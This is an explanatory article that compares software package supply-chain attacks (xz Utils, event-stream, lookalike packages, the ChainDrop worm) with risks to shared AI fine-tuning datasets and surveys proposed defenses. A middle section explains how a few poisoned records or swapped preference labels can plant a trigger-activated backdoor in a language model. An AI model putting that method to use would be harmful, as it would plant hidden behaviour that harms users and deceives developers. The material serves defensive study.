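# What open-source software compromises teach about protecting shared AI datasets

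## How software packages and AI datasets are shared

A software package is reusable code that a developer publishes for others to use in their own programs. Developers get packages from a package registry, a public service that lets programs download code by name. Two of the largest are npm, for the JavaScript language, and PyPI, the Python Package Index. AI developers similarly download training data and finished models from a dataset hub, a public service such as Hugging Face, the best known, and use them to train their own models.

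People who download software packages or AI datasets rarely know who uploaded them. Attackers have exploited this in software for years. Some took over trusted packages and added backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted on purpose. Others published malicious code under names easily mistaken for those of popular packages. Package registries responded with automatic scans and checks on publishers. How much these defenses would protect a shared dataset depends on how similar dataset sharing is to package sharing. The main concern is datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a language model that can already continue a text learns to answer requests.

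### The size of the registries and the hub

Publishing a package on npm or PyPI requires no approval. *Categorizing package registries* (2025), a catalogue of registry designs, lists both as unreviewed registries, where a newcomer can open an account, run one command, and have a package live within seconds.

The number of packages reflects that openness. *Cross-Ecosystem Packages As Multilingual* (Li, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) collected entries for 3,749,794 npm packages and 725,184 PyPI packages in January 2026. Other counts are higher. PyPI's home page shows 928,990 projects and just over 10 million releases. *The npm supply chain in 2026* (2026), a monitoring company's measurement, gives 4,334,379 npm packages on 27 August. This is an upper bound because it includes placeholders and packages with no versions left to install.

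Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026), a security vendor's report, puts downloads in 2025 at 7.97 trillion for npm and about 805 billion for PyPI. Most of these downloads come from automated build systems fetching the same packages repeatedly, so download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a package.

Hugging Face's hub hosts over 3 million models, 1 million public datasets and 2 million small applications, according to its *Hub documentation*. It has roughly as many public datasets as PyPI has projects.

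### From source code to a running program

Suppose a small package converts dates from one format to another. Its maintainer, the person with the right to publish new versions, writes the source code as text files and usually keeps them in a public repository, where anyone can read each change. To make a release, the maintainer runs a build program that gathers the source files, sometimes translates them into a form that machines run faster, and packs the result into a single file. Users install this file, which may not match the public source. The xz Utils backdoor depended on such a mismatch, which someone reading only the repository would not see.

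The maintainer then uploads the file to the registry under a new version number, using a password or an access token to prove their identity. Another developer can then type one command to have a program called a package manager download the file and unpack it in the right place. Until recently, installing an npm package was enough to run code, because maintainers could attach scripts that started automatically during the install. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that version 12 of npm's package manager, due in July 2026, would block these scripts unless the developer opts in.

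The rest of the package runs when the developer's own program calls it. The date converter then generally has the same permissions as that program. If the program can read the customer database or open a network connection, so can the date converter.

Packages also use other packages. A package that a program needs to work is called a dependency, and it has dependencies of its own. The developer lists the program's direct dependencies, and the package manager fetches those and everything they depend on. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces the dependencies of 48 open-source projects commonly used to build AI systems. The projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies. Following every list to its end produced 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, far more than any team could read.

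Dependency lists often name a range of acceptable versions, such as "2.3 or any later 2.x", so developers automatically get fixes to a package the next time they install it. They can receive a malicious release the same way, even though they may never have heard of the package.

### From example records to a model's answers

An instruction dataset is a collection of example requests, each paired with the answer that a model should learn to give. An invented record could look like this:

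```
{"instruction": "How do I keep basil fresh for a week?",
 "response": "Trim the stems, stand them in a glass of water
              and keep the glass out of direct sun."}
```

Real datasets hold thousands or millions of these. People typically still write the templates, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), but software does much of the remaining work, and other models increasingly supply the text. Stanford researchers, for instance, trained their Alpaca model on instructions they had generated with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that had itself gone through instruction training.

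The curator, who assembles the collection, removes duplicates and poor answers, converts the rest to a common format and uploads the files. Hugging Face stores them in a version-controlled repository, a folder with a history of its changes, along with a "dataset card" that describes the contents. Another developer can load the whole dataset with one line of code.

Developers seldom train on one dataset alone. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) documents a complete training recipe from Amazon in unusual detail. All the requests and answers for the instruction stage came from 17 public datasets. The team converted the records to one format, repaired malformed ones and removed those with no answer. They then searched for leaked test questions, since a model that has trained on a test's questions will score too well on it. The main check dropped a record if it matched at least half of the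 eight-word phrases sampled from any one test item. Together with two closer checks for mathematics and science tests, this removed 4,187 records. The final mixture held 9.01 million records.

The 17 datasets had sources of their own. One of them, ToolMind, draws on five earlier collections, and three models generated its answers. In software these would be indirect dependencies, which a package manager can read from a list, but for datasets somebody has to reconstruct the list from prose. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read the dataset cards, papers and blog posts behind 83 popular fine-tuning datasets, then repeat the search for every source they found. They ended up with 430 datasets and 971 links between them, and most of the links were poorly documented. The method cannot find a source that a curator forgot to mention or chose to hide, so there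 are probably more links than these.

Material passes along these links unnoticed. Caco-1.3M, one of the datasets that Li and colleagues traced, contains 37.95% of the questions in a mathematics test called Omni-MATH. Its makers had not added the test directly, but they had included two other datasets that contained it. This was an accident, but a planted record would travel the same way unless a filter happened to drop it.

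During fine-tuning, the training program gives the model a request from the mixture, computes the probability the model assigns to the recorded answer, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that answer slightly more probable. Only the model's side of each record counts toward the adjustment. In the Rufus-Air mixture, that was 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens (word fragments). Chang and colleagues made three passes over the mixture on 512 processors.

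A further round often follows on a preference dataset, which holds pairs of answers to the same request, marked to show which is better:

```
{"prompt":   "How do I keep basil fresh for a week?",
 "chosen":   "Stand the trimmed stems in a glass of water.",
 "rejected": "Basil is a herb in the mint family."}
```

*Instella* (2025) describes both rounds of training for a small open model. Its developers first trained it on 2.3 million instruction records from other groups' collections. They then applied direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a preference dataset that another laboratory had made for its model OLMo 2. *Olmo 3* (2025) reuses parts of that dataset, combining prompts from two of its subsets with prompts from its developers' own instruction data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes new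 mixtures built from existing preference datasets. When adding mathematics and code, its curators kept only pairs in which the chosen answer had a higher automatic score than the rejected one.

The finished model answers requests that don't appear in any of the records. Its developers may also upload it to the hub, where strangers fine-tune it again and publish the result.

### How a few examples can plant a behavior

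A poisoned example is a training example that someone plants to change how the trained model behaves. As a harmless illustration, suppose a curator shares 10,000 cooking questions with sensible answers. Fifty of the questions contain the words "purple teapot", and only their answers, which are otherwise normal, end with "Quack."

Fine-tuning searches for weights that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. In symbols, it tries to minimize the loss

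L(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ),

where xᵢ is a request, yᵢ its recorded answer, θ the weights, and the sum runs over all records. Consider only the choice of whether to quack at the end. A model that ignores the teapot can do no better than to quack at random in 0.5% of its answers, the overall rate in the data. With natural logarithms, that leaves a loss of about 315 over the whole dataset. A model that quacks when it reads "purple teapot" and at no other time can bring this part of the loss close to zero. Training therefore pushes the weights toward the link between phrase and quack. The phrase has become a trigger, the input that activates a backdoor.

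Adding clean data does not contradict the link, because the clean records never mention a purple teapot. With another 90,000 ordinary recipes, the loss from ignoring the phrase would rise to about 430, although the 50 records would be a much smaller share of the training data. Real training stops well short of the minimum, so the arithmetic shows which way training pushes the model but does not guarantee that the model ends up quacking. Experiments are needed to find how many examples are enough in practice.

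Someone who tests the model on ordinary cooking questions will find nothing odd. An attacker would want something more useful than a quack, such as a security flaw in the code that a programming assistant writes for a specific company.

Preference data allows a less noticeable version of this attack. The attacker can leave every answer unchanged and swap the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the pairs whose prompt contains the trigger phrase. Training then favors the worse answer whenever the phrase appears.

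*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) also discusses backdoors and triggers, but the backdoors it describes are hidden changes to a model's architecture, the structure of its computation. The teapot model has an ordinary architecture, and its backdoor is in the weight values it learned through normal training.

### Counterparts, and where they part

The two life cycles line up roughly as follows.

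| Software package | AI dataset |
|---|---|
| Maintainer, who writes and publishes the code | Curator, who selects and publishes the records |
| Dependency | Dataset in a training mixture |
| Build | Training run |
| Running program | Model behavior |

A curator who holds the right to publish new versions is also the dataset's maintainer in the ordinary sense. The comparison in the third row is the least exact. A maintainer usually builds a package once, before uploading it, and thousands of users install the same file. Training happens after the download, and each developer trains separately, on a different data mixture and often on a different base model. The same 50 teapot records could therefore produce a reliable quack in one model and have no effect on another.

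The difference in the last row has the largest consequences. Code acts when it runs, while a training example acts only through the model trained on it. A malicious package can copy passwords from a developer's machine within seconds of installation, and somebody who finds the offending lines can usually work out what they do. A record in a text file has no effect until training has blended it with millions of others, and any effect then falls first on the people who use the model. The loader, the code that reads a dataset's files and prepares them for use, is an exception because it is ordinary software and can do harm directly.

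Cesarano and Monperrus make a related distinction between symbolic artifacts, such as scripts, whose behavior a person can infer by reading them, and trained artifacts, such as model weights, whose behavior nobody can infer from inspection alone. A dataset has features of both. Anyone can read all 50 teapot records, including the quacks, but finding out whether they work requires training a model on them and asking it about a purple teapot.

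## How xz Utils, event-stream and lookalike packages were compromised

To get malicious code onto developers' machines, an attacker has to publish it under a name that developers already use, or one close enough to fool them, and put it where nobody is likely to read it. In the xz Utils and event-stream attacks, a stranger gained publishing rights by offering to help an overstretched maintainer. Typosquatters publish under lookalike names, so they don't need anyone's permission. Since 2025, some attackers have stolen maintainers' credentials and used self-spreading programs to publish with them.

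### xz Utils

xz Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin designed its file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and it became a common way to pack Linux software. Many other programs load its library, liblzma. On several Linux systems one of those programs is the SSH server, which administrators use to log in to a machine from a distance, so a backdoor in a compression library could open the whole machine.

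*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the takeover from public emails and code changes. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a first patch, or proposed change, which added a file of text-editor settings. More patches followed, all of which look harmless even in retrospect. Collin first accepted one of Jia Tan's patches into the code in February 2022.

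The pressure began that April, when an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that the project would not progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the project. On 29 June Collin described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer already.

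Kumar's and Ens's email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked data, so both people were probably invented to pressure Collin. That evidence is circumstantial, but the emails had the effect an attacker would have wanted. Jia Tan joined the project's GitHub organization in October 2022 and was merging changes directly by 30 December, which requires commit access, the right to alter the official source code. Jia Tan first built a release, version 5.4.2, in March 2023.

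Some of the next changes look like preparation. In March 2023 Jia Tan redirected bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs, to their own address. In June an account named Hans Jansen contributed a speed improvement that let the library choose between versions of a function at startup. The backdoor later used this mechanism to take control at that early stage. In July Jia Tan turned the feature off in the OSS-Fuzz tests, citing a technical conflict. Each step could have an innocent explanation, but Jansen had no other online presence and returned in 2024 to promote the backdoored release.

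On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to the public repository, hidden inside binary test files. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for testing. Many of these files were handmade, as the project's notes had long explained, so reviewers had no readable source to compare them with. A reviewer who opened one would expect to see meaningless bytes.

The test files did nothing by themselves. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, the packed file from which Linux distributions build their own packages. It contained a build script, build-to-host.m4, that was missing from the repository. Release archives often include such extra scripts, so its presence was not suspicious, but Jia Tan had altered this copy. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, published the code that it set off:

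1. The altered script read a test file that was supposedly corrupt, swapped a few characters to repair it, decompressed it and ran the result.
2. That result was a second script. It opened another test file, repeatedly discarded 1,024 bytes and kept the next 2,048, then unscrambled and decompressed what remained.
3. This produced a third script, which checked the machine. It continued only on 64-bit x86 Linux with the standard GNU tools, and only during the building of a Debian or RPM package, the formats that the large distributions use. If everything matched, it changed the build so that the backdoor went into liblzma.

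A developer who compiled xz privately would therefore have got a clean library. Freund thought the last check was probably meant to hinder investigators. None of the project's tests in version 5.6.0 used the two files, a clue that anyone who checked could have found.

OpenSSH, the usual SSH server, does not use liblzma directly. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora modify it to communicate with systemd, the software that starts and supervises services, and the systemd library they add for this loaded liblzma. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that the server calls when it checks a login key. Ordinary users could log in as before, but the attacker could hide any command at the start of a connection and the server would run it without a login.

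The attacker ran into technical trouble almost immediately. Users of the Gentoo distribution reported crashes on the day of the release, apparently from a genuine bug in Jansen's feature. On 4 March Red Hat's distributions began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory mistakes, and the errors pointed to the backdoor's entry point. Jia Tan committed a decoy fix on 8 March. The real fix came a day later, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files and said the new versions would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 followed the same day.

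Time may also have been short. A developer with no connection to the attack had proposed that systemd stop loading liblzma, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. This would have cut the backdoor off from the SSH server. Later that month, Jansen and other unknown accounts urged Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Debian did so on 27 March, and the next day Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

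Andres Freund, a developer who describes himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian system used a lot of processor time. He had also seen Valgrind errors. When he timed a login that was bound to fail, it took 0.299 seconds without the backdoored library and 0.807 seconds with it, because the backdoor was slowly searching the server's tables of function names in memory. Freund first suspected Debian's package, then traced the fault to the original project. He warned Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March 2024 and published his findings on 29 March.

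Freund reported the backdoor 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0 and 29 months after the attacker's first patch. The backdoored versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux, including Debian's testing branch and the Fedora 40 beta. If the backdoor's search had been faster, Freund might not have had a delay to investigate, although the Valgrind errors could still have led someone to the backdoor.

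### event-stream

event-stream is a small npm package that helps programs handle data piece by piece. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, put its use at more than 1.5 million downloads a week, with over 1,500 other packages depending on it. Its creator, who goes by dominictarr, had written more than 450 npm packages and no longer had much interest in this one.

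Between early August and early September 2018, an account named right9ctrl offered to help maintain event-stream. The newcomer proposed adding a flatmap function, which another user had requested about three years earlier. The maintainer, dominictarr, accepted and gave the account full publishing rights.

Nobody had to pressure the maintainer of event-stream into sharing publishing rights. In *statement on event-stream compromise*, dominictarr (2018) explained that he had written the code for fun and got nothing from maintaining a popular package once it stopped being fun. He had shared publishing rights before, as many npm developers did, and right9ctrl seemed to be actually trying to help. He said this custom had worked well until bitcoin became popular, and suggested that users either pay maintainers or help maintain the packages themselves.

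right9ctrl began with useful chores, such as updating dependencies and improving the examples. On 9 September the account added a new dependency, flatmap-stream, which went out with event-stream 3.3.6. The date comes from npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) and agrees with the record of code changes. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in a catalog kept by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, gives 4 September instead.

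The dependency was not yet malicious. event-stream asked for flatmap-stream 0.1.0 or any later compatible version, and on 5 October version 0.1.1 appeared with the attack inside. From then on, a fresh installation of event-stream 3.3.6 fetched the malicious code automatically, although nobody had touched event-stream itself. (The abstract by Arvanitis and colleagues gives 5 October as the day a user announced the problem, but their own timeline has it as the day of the malicious release.)

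Version ranges helped the attacker a second time. right9ctrl removed flatmap-stream from event-stream's source code and released the result as version 4.0.0, so anyone who inspected the newest code would not have found the dependency. But many projects specified "3.3.5 or any later 3.x", so their package managers installed 3.3.6 instead of 4.0.0.

Reading flatmap-stream's public source on GitHub would not have revealed the malicious code either. The package had a normal program file and a minified copy, which is the same program with the spaces removed and the names shortened. Both looked harmless on GitHub, but the minified copy in the published package had extra code at the end. CNCF notes that npm did not require an uploaded package to match its public source.

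As in xz, most of the payload was in a file that pretended to be test data. It had three parts:

- The first part, the extra code in the minified file, read the disguised data and tried to decrypt it. As the key it used the one-line description of whatever project was running it. Only the description of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app, worked. In any other project the decryption failed, and the code suppressed the error.
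- The second part ran on the machines of Copay's developers, and only while they were building a version for release. It wrote the third part into a barcode-reading file that the app already included, then reset the file's timestamps so that the file appeared unchanged.
- The third part ran on the devices of Copay's users. It looked for wallets with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys, which are enough to spend the money, to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

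The two detailed analyses disagree on whether the code took account data only from wallets above those limits. npm said it did, but Arvanitis and colleagues read the code as sending the account credentials whatever the balance and applying the limits only to the private keys. Copay at first said that no affected build had reached the public, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 through 5.1.0 contained the malicious code.

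The narrow target kept the attack quiet, but the first part still had to attempt the decryption everywhere it ran. It called a function that the makers of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, had deprecated, or marked as outdated. Calling such a function prints a warning, and on 29 October a developer reported an unexplained one from nodemon, a tool that used event-stream. On 20 November another user recognized the cause as a probable attack and reported it to the event-stream project. npm removed the malicious packages on 26 November, 52 days after the release of flatmap-stream 0.1.1.

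npm published no download count for the malicious version of event-stream alone. Retellings of the incident often say that people downloaded the malicious code 8 million times. CNCF estimates over 12 million, which is about what 1.5 million downloads a week would total over eight weeks. Counting only the 52 days gives about 11 million. Both calculations use the downloads of every event-stream version, including older ones without the dependency, so 8 million is plausible but unconfirmed. Downloads are also a poor measure of the damage, because the code could steal only from people who used Copay.

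### Lookalike names

A typosquatter can wait for someone to make a mistake, without first winning over a maintainer. Nikolai Tschacher measured how often this happens for his 2016 bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, *Typosquatting in Programming Language Package Managers*. He uploaded more than 200 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. Some had misspelled names, and others had names a developer might reasonably guess, such as urllib2, which already came with Python 2.

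Each package contained a small program that ran during installation. It reported basic facts about the machine to a university server and told the user they had installed the wrong package. Over several months the server received 45,334 requests from 17,289 internet addresses. The program ran with administrator rights for at least 43.6% of those addresses, so a real attacker could have taken over those machines.

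PyPI accounted for 15,221 of the addresses, RubyGems for 1,631 and npm for 525. Tschacher used different names on each registry, so the figures can't be used to compare how carefully each registry's users type. Addresses also don't match people exactly, because an office can share one address, and an automated build system with a misspelled name in its settings will repeat the mistake every time it runs. Still, the experiment showed that someone with no reputation could get code running on thousands of machines by choosing names well.

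In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) examined by hand 174 malicious packages that attackers had used against npm, PyPI and RubyGems between November 2015 and November 2019. They found the packages through public reports and included only those whose code they could still obtain, since registries normally delete malicious packages.

Typosquatting was the method in 61% of cases. In 56%, the malicious code ran during installation, as in Tschacher's experiment. About two fifths of the packages checked for some condition before acting, a simpler version of what the event-stream attacker did. Packages were available for an average of 209 days before someone publicly reported them. The catalog includes only attacks that someone noticed, and undiscovered packages may have lasted longer.

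Lookalike names can also fool someone who is reading a name rather than typing it. On 17 June 2026, an attacker republished 141 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, in about 45 minutes. *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack* (Makari) reports that each new release had one additional dependency, easy-day-js. This was a malicious copy of dayjs, a popular library for handling dates, and a separate account had published it the day before. A developer who saw the name in a list of dependencies could easily have taken it for an ordinary package. The main Mastra package alone had 918,000 downloads a week, so the attacker did not need to rely on developers mistyping a name.

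Small campaigns can run for years. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages, the first of which dates from August 2023. By October 2026 they had averaged about 5,000 downloads each, which is very little on npm.

### Worms that publish themselves

The attackers behind xz and event-stream spent weeks or years on one project, but a worm, a program that spreads copies of itself, can compromise hundreds of packages in a morning. Developers' machines often hold the access tokens used to publish their packages. A malicious package can steal those tokens during installation, use them to add itself to the developer's own packages, and spread to the people who install them.

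Shai-Hulud is the best-known family of npm worms. CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*, citing the security company Aikido, dates its first wave to 16 September 2025 and its second to 24 November. Another wave on 11 May 2026 began with 84 malicious files across 42 packages in six minutes. By the end of that day, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, had counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages. The worm's source code became public the next day, and other attackers began to adapt it.

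One of the adaptations was ChainDrop, on 4 August 2026. It started with the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained keyv, a storage library with about 154 million downloads a week, and several related packages. Microsoft thinks the attacker used stolen credentials, but nobody has established how the attacker got them.

According to *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), the attacker pushed a change to keyv's public repository at 09:02 UTC that looked like routine preparation for a release. It contained many one-line updates to version numbers, but it also added two malicious files and an instruction to run one of them during installation. The change included a test that required the instruction to be present, which made the instruction look intentional. The attacker deleted the test 21 minutes later, just before the release. Another edit ensured that npm would offer the new version to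 everyone as the latest.

At 09:35 the project's own automated system built and published keyv 6.0.0. By 10:28 it had published ten more of Wray's packages. All 11 carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of where, how and from what source a file was made. The statements were true because the official system had built the packages from the public repository. ChainDrop began with malicious files that were in both keyv's repository and its published package, whereas in the older xz and flatmap-stream cases the published files contained code that the repositories lacked.

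Installing an infected package started a script that downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and used it to run the worm. Unit 42 (2026) found that the package's original code was intact and that the installation finished without errors or warnings. In the background, the worm collected credentials for npm, GitHub and cloud services. When it found a usable npm token, it listed every package the token's owner could publish, downloaded each one, inserted itself, raised the version number and published the new version.

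These later releases did not match their public source. Microsoft notes that many had no corresponding change on GitHub, because the worm altered the finished packages directly. The worm could also use a stolen GitHub token to add settings files to a victim's repositories, which could start the malware when somebody opened the project in Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, or Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that npm's new block on installation scripts did not protect developers who still used npm versions before 12. The settings files also gave the worm a way in that did not involve npm.

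The payload also included a typosquatting attack, which Unit 42 did not see run. If the payload had run in the release system of OpenSearch's JavaScript client, it would have added a dependency called @opensearch/setup, whose name imitates the project's real prefix, @opensearch-project.

Detection was much faster than in the older cases. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, monitors new npm releases and flagged the malicious ones within minutes of publication. Elastic Security Labs (2026) dates its automated alert to "5:39 AM EST", which would be four minutes after the release of keyv 6.0.0 if that means daylight time, or just over an hour after it if it means standard time. The first public alarm, a message on one of Wray's repositories, came at 10:17. npm began removing packages at 10:39 and restored the previous version of keyv at about 11:15. By then the worm was well established outside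 Wray's packages, where its first victim had appeared at 09:38, three minutes after the initial release.

Published counts of the infected packages range from about 400 to over 2,200, largely because some sources count packages and others count versions. Likhith lists 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions by 13:20. Versions far outnumber packages because the worm republished dozens of old versions of some packages. SecurityWeek's *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack* rounds the same figures to 440 and 2,200. Socket, another security company, verified 2,251 versions of 452 packages, according to Integrity360 (2026). Microsoft's "more than 400" and the "more than 430" in Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) are consistent with these package counts.

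TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* counts versions as packages in its headline. The article quotes Aikido's count of 868 packages and 1,381 versions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) also gives a figure of over 1,300 package versions.

Aikido counted 868 packages, almost twice as many as StepSecurity and Socket found, but far fewer versions. The confusion of units does not explain this difference. Likhith says StepSecurity's list is probably incomplete, and Chainguard found no complete list that anyone had independently verified. The best-supported estimate is about 450 packages and 2,200 versions, since two companies arrived at nearly the same numbers, but the number of packages could be higher. The "two billion monthly downloads" in many reports refers to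 the packages' normal downloads, not downloads of the worm.

The table compares the attacks. Its last column starts from the first malicious release, so it leaves out the 14 months Jia Tan spent gaining commit access to xz.

| Attack | How the attacker gained the right to publish | Where the payload hid | What exposed it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz Utils | Contributed useful patches while apparently fake accounts pressed for a new maintainer | Binary test files, which a script found only in the release archive unpacked | Slow SSH logins and memory errors | 34 days to the public warning |
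| event-stream | Offered to help a maintainer who had lost interest | Encrypted test data in a new dependency, with the code to unlock it only in the published file | A deprecation warning in another tool | 46 days to identification, 52 to removal |
| Lookalike packages | Opened an account and chose a similar name | Usually code that ran during installation | Varied | 209 days on average for all 174 packages in the catalog by Ohm and colleagues, lookalikes or not |
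| ChainDrop | Took over a maintainer's GitHub account, then stole other publishers' tokens | Two added files and an installation script | Automated monitoring and a public message | Minutes to the first automated flag, 43 minutes to the public alarm |

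## Three views on how far the comparison holds

Software developers responded to attacks like these with scans, signatures, records of where each file came from and lists of what each program contains. People who work on AI security disagree about how much these defenses would help protect a shared dataset. Some want to extend them to datasets now, while the habits of AI development are still forming (the extension view). Others think data needs its own defenses because its effect appears only after training (the new-defenses view). Several security researchers would first secure the ordinary code and credentials around the data, since attackers can already use those (the basics-first view).

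These people seldom answer one another, and many write mainly about trained models. Some of their arguments fit instruction and preference datasets better than others do.

### Extend the software defenses now

Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for extending the comparison. It treats a training run as a kind of build. The source and dependencies are the training framework, the code for the model's architecture and the datasets, and the resulting package is the model. The paper also treats cleaning or enlarging a dataset as a build, with the new dataset as its product.

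If that is right, the two standard worries about software apply to datasets with little change. One is that a program may depend on code nobody knew it used. Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library, was so disruptive partly because the library sat as many as twelve layers down in some programs' dependencies. A bad dataset could sit just as deep in a training mixture. The other worry is that somebody may alter a file on its way from its maker to its user.

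Software developers answer the first worry with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a program. A provenance record adds how the program was made, and a signature protects that record from later changes. Chaudhuri and colleagues would do the same for data. Whoever cleans a dataset would publish the result as a new dataset, with its own provenance document and a link to the original. If a dataset later turned out to be bad, its users could look up which models to examine and retrain. They could also block the dataset automatically before spending money on another training run.

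The argument for doing this now comes from experience. Software developers had to change their working practices and refit old infrastructure after attackers had exploited it, and Google found provenance hard to add to existing training workflows. Convenience also matters. Hugging Face let people sign their models with GPG keys, an older signing method, but few did, probably because managing the keys was a chore. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore want training frameworks and hubs to do the signing, so that developers don't have to change their code.

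They concede that the contents of a dataset may change through cleaning and copying without a new version number, that people can't realistically review a large dataset after every change, and that training is often a series of improvised steps that nobody records in one place. They also leave open whether to sign datasets at all, and how detailed the records should be. A record that only names the cooking dataset described earlier would show that a model had used it. A record that lists every example could show whether the 50 teapot examples had survived the developer's filters, but it would be larger and take more work to produce.

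Chaudhuri and colleagues say that Google's internal controls, together with SLSA, the public standard that grew out of them, address nearly every risk their paper describes. Their claim is more convincing for tampering than for poisoning. They rely on early data cleaning to deal with outside data that arrives already poisoned, which is a different kind of defense from a signature or a provenance record. They also leave the quality of a model's behavior to a separate paper.

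A year later, six government agencies answered Google's question about signing datasets with a yes. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organizations to:

- sign the data they use for fine-tuning and for learning from human preferences, and have each person who revises a dataset sign the revision;
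- keep a signed ledger of changes that nobody can edit afterwards;
- check the training database's certificate at the start of each run, and stop the run if the check fails;
- consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data is free of known compromised material.

The agencies' best example involves image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. When a website's registration lapses, an attacker can buy the address and replace the pictures. The agencies estimate that an effective attack on some datasets could cost as little as $60. If the curator publishes a hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) for every picture, users can discard any picture that no longer matches. This standard software technique stops the poisoning attack only because the hash was computed from a good original, and it would not catch a picture that the attacker had supplied from the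 start.

The agencies write that data poisoning "must be addressed from a supply chain perspective". They also say that nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering out malicious data, and they call filtering a best-effort task.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, is building the tools. Mihai Maruseac, who co-wrote the Google paper, leads its AI working group and now works on security at OpenAI. In *Signing the Future* (2026), an OpenSSF podcast interview, he said that model hubs have the same malware problem as registries such as PyPI. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's signing format, which can cover a model's weights, settings and datasets with a single signature. Maruseac said in the interview that the software treats a model as a folder of files, so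 adapting it to datasets would need almost no new code.

His larger aim is to connect the signed records of every step, so that a developer could mark one dataset as bad and get a list of every model trained on it. Maruseac (2025), in the description of a conference talk, suggested that this could identify models trained on poisoned data before anyone deployed them.

Dataset signing has advanced more slowly than the simple code would suggest. NVIDIA signs the new models on its hub, but in July 2026 Maruseac still described signing datasets as something the group wanted to do. Google had planned it in 2024, and Google (2025) listed it again as a future goal.

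Inventories also have official support. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of an SBOM for AI. The group reasoned that AI systems are also software, so the ordinary SBOM still applies and only needs additions. Those additions include models and datasets, and the guidance is voluntary, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

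In his talk *Attacks from Wonderland*, Magill (2024), a vice president at Sonatype, connects xz directly to poisoned training data. He compares both with an attack that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in his Turing Award lecture. A compiler translates source code into a form that machines run. Thompson imagined a rigged compiler that would add a backdoor to the login program and copy itself into every new version of the compiler, while the source code of both stayed clean. Magill argues that training could take the compiler's place. A poisoned coding assistant would act one step earlier, by writing faulty source code for the compiler to translate.

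Magill recommends inventories for both software and AI, although he says that preventing such attacks may be impossible. An inventory would list the datasets used to train a suspicious coding assistant, but someone would first have to suspect the assistant.

### Give data defenses of its own

Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, start from the opposite claim, that reproducible builds, version numbers and signed attestations "do not transfer to AI systems". Those defenses depend on a process giving the same result each time and on version numbers showing which versions work together. Cesarano and Monperrus give three structural reasons why these assumptions fail for AI.

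The first is non-determinism, which means that two identical training runs produce different models. Part of the cause is rounding. In the arithmetic most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A graphics processor splits long sums among many small units, and the order in which it combines their results can vary. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences grow over millions of steps.

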